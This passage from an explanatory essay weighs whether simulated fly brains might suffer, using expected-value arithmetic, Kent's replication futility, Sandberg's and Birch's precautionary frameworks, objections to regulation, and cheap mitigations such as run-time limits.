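The calculation goes wrong if F and M depend on each other. Suppose someone thinks two views of what feeling requires are equally likely. If broad organisation is enough, they give flies a 0.5 chance of feeling and the model a 0.02 chance of having what feeling requires. If feeling needs something close to the detailed chemistry of a vertebrate brain, those chances fall to 0.1 and zero. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.01, but the correct answer is ½ × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0045, which means 45 expected feeling flies instead of 27. Multiplying the averages understates the risk because the view that gives flies the higher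 chance also gives the model the higher chance.

### The forecast is a date, not a factor

The claim that the problem is decades away should not be a factor in this multiplication. F, D and M are each the probability that something is true, whereas the claim is a forecast of when a better model will arrive and raise M. Dividing the 0.0027 by ten because good emulations are far off would count the model's crudeness twice, since M already accounts for it.

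Dates do matter to the total risk over time. If people run 10,000 copies of the crude model every year for 20 years, the yearly figures add up to 540. A single year with the better model adds 810. So even if very little worry is justified now, ignoring the problem could still be a mistake, because most of the risk might come in the first year or two after a breakthrough.

### Do identical copies count separately?

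The figure of 27 depends on the assumption that 10,000 identical flies matter 10,000 times as much as one. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent questions this kind of assumption for happy human lives. Kent imagines that Alice and many other people are about to die, and that we can scan their brains and run the rest of their lives as software, cut off from the world. Kent finds it hard to believe that running Alice's life a billion times, exactly the same each time, would be as good as running a billion different people's lives once each. Each repetition might add less than a new life would, or it might add nothing, a view Kent calls "replication futility".

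Functionalism gives some support to replication futility. If an experience depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. Machines are also hard to count. As Kent points out, one could mentally divide every wire in a computer in two and describe the computer as several computers running in parallel.

A functionalist can count identical running copies of a fly's brain as separate flies. Two calculators that each add 2 and 3 perform two additions, even though the sum is the same. Similarly, the organisation of the brain could determine what a fly feels, while the number of running copies determines how many flies feel it.

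Replication futility is also harder to believe about suffering than about happiness. If it were true, switching off 9,999 of 10,000 identical flies in agony would do no good, because the same experience would continue in the last one. Someone who gives each view an even chance would count about 13.5 expected flies instead of 27, so this disagreement matters much less than the one about M.

Kent argues that any discount applied to identical lives should also apply to nearly identical ones, because a slightly different shade in one pixel of Alice's vision could hardly make a repeated life much more valuable. Kent then asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's. Anyone who discounts simulated flies for being alike may have to discount living flies in the same laboratory too.

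### Sandberg's principle

Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, people who run a virtual animal should assume that it "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and care for it accordingly. In the worked example, this means setting D and M to 1, which leaves only the doubt about flies.

Evidence can overturn the assumption, and Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* asked Sandberg what would count against it. A simple case would be electrical activity nothing like the living animal's, which would suggest that the simulation wasn't close at all. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also mean there was no consciousness, but he thought this was getting closer to something worrying.

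By that test, today's fly model probably doesn't qualify for protection, since unlike a living brain it is completely silent without stimulation. The principle is still useful because it makes the modeller responsible for finding such a difference between the model and a living fly before assuming that the model feels nothing.

A bigger weakness of the principle is that an emulated fly would get only as much care as a living one, which is very little. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British licensing system for animal experiments, which covers living vertebrates and cephalopods but not flies. Even for an emulated mouse, the principle might not achieve much in the United States. Chomanski notes that the Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. The principle works best for someone who already thinks we should treat the original animal well.

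### Birch's proportionate precaution

Jonathan Birch starts from the same uncertainty but doesn't tie the emulation's treatment to the animal's. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch suggests asking whether something is a sentience candidate instead of whether it is sentient. Birch considers adult insects to be candidates, and argues in the book itself that a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect would be one too if it behaved in the ways that qualify the living insect.

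Today's fly model doesn't behave that way, partly because it can't learn. Birch would take such behaviour at face value in a neuron-by-neuron emulation, because the emulation wasn't trained on human writing and so can't have learned what people find convincing, as a chatbot can. His reasoning needs qualifying for flies like Eon's, whose movements come from trained controllers.

It would be reckless or negligent to risk making a candidate suffer without considering precautions. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to choose the precautions, with experts supplying the facts, and he proposes four tests for whether a precaution is proportionate. Suppose the proposed precaution is that an independent committee must approve any experiment that activates the harm-detecting neurons of a faithful fly emulation.

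- The precaution must be permissible in principle, given human rights and the values people share. A review committee easily passes.
- It must be adequate, which means reducing the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, as far as any permissible option would. This one might fail if most of the flies are on hobbyists' laptops.
- It must be reasonably necessary, so it shouldn't cost more than it has to. Approving each type of experiment might pass, but approving each run wouldn't.
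- It must be consistent with how we treat comparable animals, unless there is a good reason for the difference, and it mustn't create a serious new risk. If delays sent researchers back to experiments on living mice, the panel would have to think again.

Birch sets no probability at which precautions become necessary, arguing that any threshold would be arbitrary and that nobody agrees on the probabilities. The 0.0027 in the example therefore wouldn't determine whether the fly needs precautions. Having no threshold is sensible when the numbers are guesses, but it makes the outcome hard to predict, and two panels might reach opposite decisions about the same fly.

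Birch also thinks regulation should be designed for the systems that may plausibly come next, before they exist. In the example, that means preparing for an M of 0.3 while M is still 0.01. One proposal is to license companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate. These companies would have to follow a code of practice, which might require them to justify the work to an independent panel, publicly report any behaviour that would suggest sentience in an animal, and disclose how many candidates they create.

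Sandberg's principle is easier for a single researcher to apply, without waiting for a panel. Birch's approach is better suited to making public rules, because it doesn't copy the gaps in animal law and makes people consider the downsides of a precaution. For the 2024 model, both lead to much the same conclusion, that it needs no special protection but its makers should reassess it as it improves.

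### Objections to taking precautions

One objection is that tiny probabilities will dominate every decision. If the chance that a program feels is one in a billion and there are a trillion copies, the expected number of feeling programs is 1,000. The copies of a very short program could then seem to matter more than a barn full of real animals.

This is a serious problem for anyone who acts on the expected number alone. Bradley and Saad avoid part of it by giving moral consideration only where the evidence supports a "non-negligible" probability that a system has interests, though this leaves open what counts as negligible. Birch requires positive evidence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined someone who warns against using antibacterial soap on Tuesdays because it causes the bacteria unbearable pain, but says Wednesdays are fine. We can't prove that bacteria feel nothing, but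 we can ignore the advice because no evidence favours it over the alternatives.

Estimates for fly models have more support than those for bacteria, because there is evidence about living flies and about which circuits the models copy. But nobody can tell whether M is 0.01 or 0.0001, and the expected number of feeling flies is 27 at the first value and 0.27 at the second. An estimate this uncertain is a good reason to take precautions only if they require little money or effort.

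In a commentary on Birch's framework, Zuradzki asks for a better justification of the priority it gives to not overlooking sentience, one that accounts for differences between domains. That seems fair here. Overlooking sentience in an unresponsive hospital patient could leave a person in agony without pain relief, which is cheap and which doctors know how to give. A fly model is much less likely to be sentient, and nobody is sure what would help.

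Another objection is that precautions will burden research. Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at, or knowingly risks, creating artificial experience. Birch thinks the idea deserves discussion but may go beyond what is reasonably necessary, and told 80,000 Hours that outlawing attempts at brain emulation would be a mistake. The burden of milder rules could also outweigh their benefits. Chomanski points to how little solid evidence there is that ethics review boards protect the subjects of existing research, and expects people with money or prestige at stake to try to influence any licensing system.

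As an alternative, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep some of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but Chomanski admits it would also give them a reason to hope for it. The scheme would be hard to apply to flies until courts could tell whether an emulated fly had suffered.

The most important objection is that precautions could harm living animals by delaying emulations that might replace them in experiments. Birch sees some inconsistency in blocking such research to protect beings that might be sentient when the alternative is experimenting on animals that clearly are.

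The worked example can show when replacement helps. A living fly feels with probability F, and each copy feels with probability F × D × M. The number of copies that carry the same risk as one living fly is therefore

F / (F × D × M) = 1 / (D × M)

F cancels out, so this comparison doesn't depend on how likely flies are to feel. One living fly carries the same risk as about 111 copies with the crude model, or fewer than four with the better model. This assumes that the experiment is equally bad for a living fly and for a copy that feels.

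That is good news for replacement, but only if the ease of running simulated flies doesn't lead researchers to do many more experiments. The temptation will be strong because, as Bradley and Saad note, emulations would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run. The crude model also spares live flies only in experiments where it is a real substitute. More accurate models could replace more animals, but Sandberg said in a talk reported by Gizmodo that developing them will probably require tests on living animals.

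### Cheap measures

Some precautions cost so little that even a small risk could justify them. Each depends on an assumption about how an emulation might suffer.

- **Leaving out pain pathways.** In a fly, a modeller could start by deleting the 30 heat-sensing neurons in the abdomen that made living flies flee. This assumes that the modeller has found the right neurons, and that pain is the main way the fly could suffer. It would also ruin an experiment about pain.
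- **Simulated painkillers.** Sandberg thinks these could work far better than real ones, because a programmer can simply remove the signals that correspond to pain. Unlike deletion, this can last for just part of an experiment. It assumes that the suffering comes from those signals. If it starts somewhere further along, blocking them might stop the fly from reacting to harm without making it feel any better.
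- **Limits on run time.** These assume that suffering adds up over time, and that ending a run does the fly no great harm of its own. The limit should apply to simulated time, because a fast computer could put a fly through a week in an hour. It should also cover all the copies together, since 10,000 runs of one second each come to almost three hours of fly time.
- **Fewer repeated runs.** If a simulation has no randomness, running it again with the same inputs gives the same result, so a researcher can save the first result and reuse it. This prevents suffering only if identical copies count separately, but it costs almost nothing either way.
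- **No unnecessary punishment signals.** A hobbyist who wants a fly to play a video game could reward good moves instead of punishing bad ones. This assumes that a punishment signal is more likely than a missing reward to feel bad, which seems plausible but isn't certain.

Limits on run time and repeated runs are probably the best place to start, because they can reduce suffering even if nobody knows which neurons cause it.
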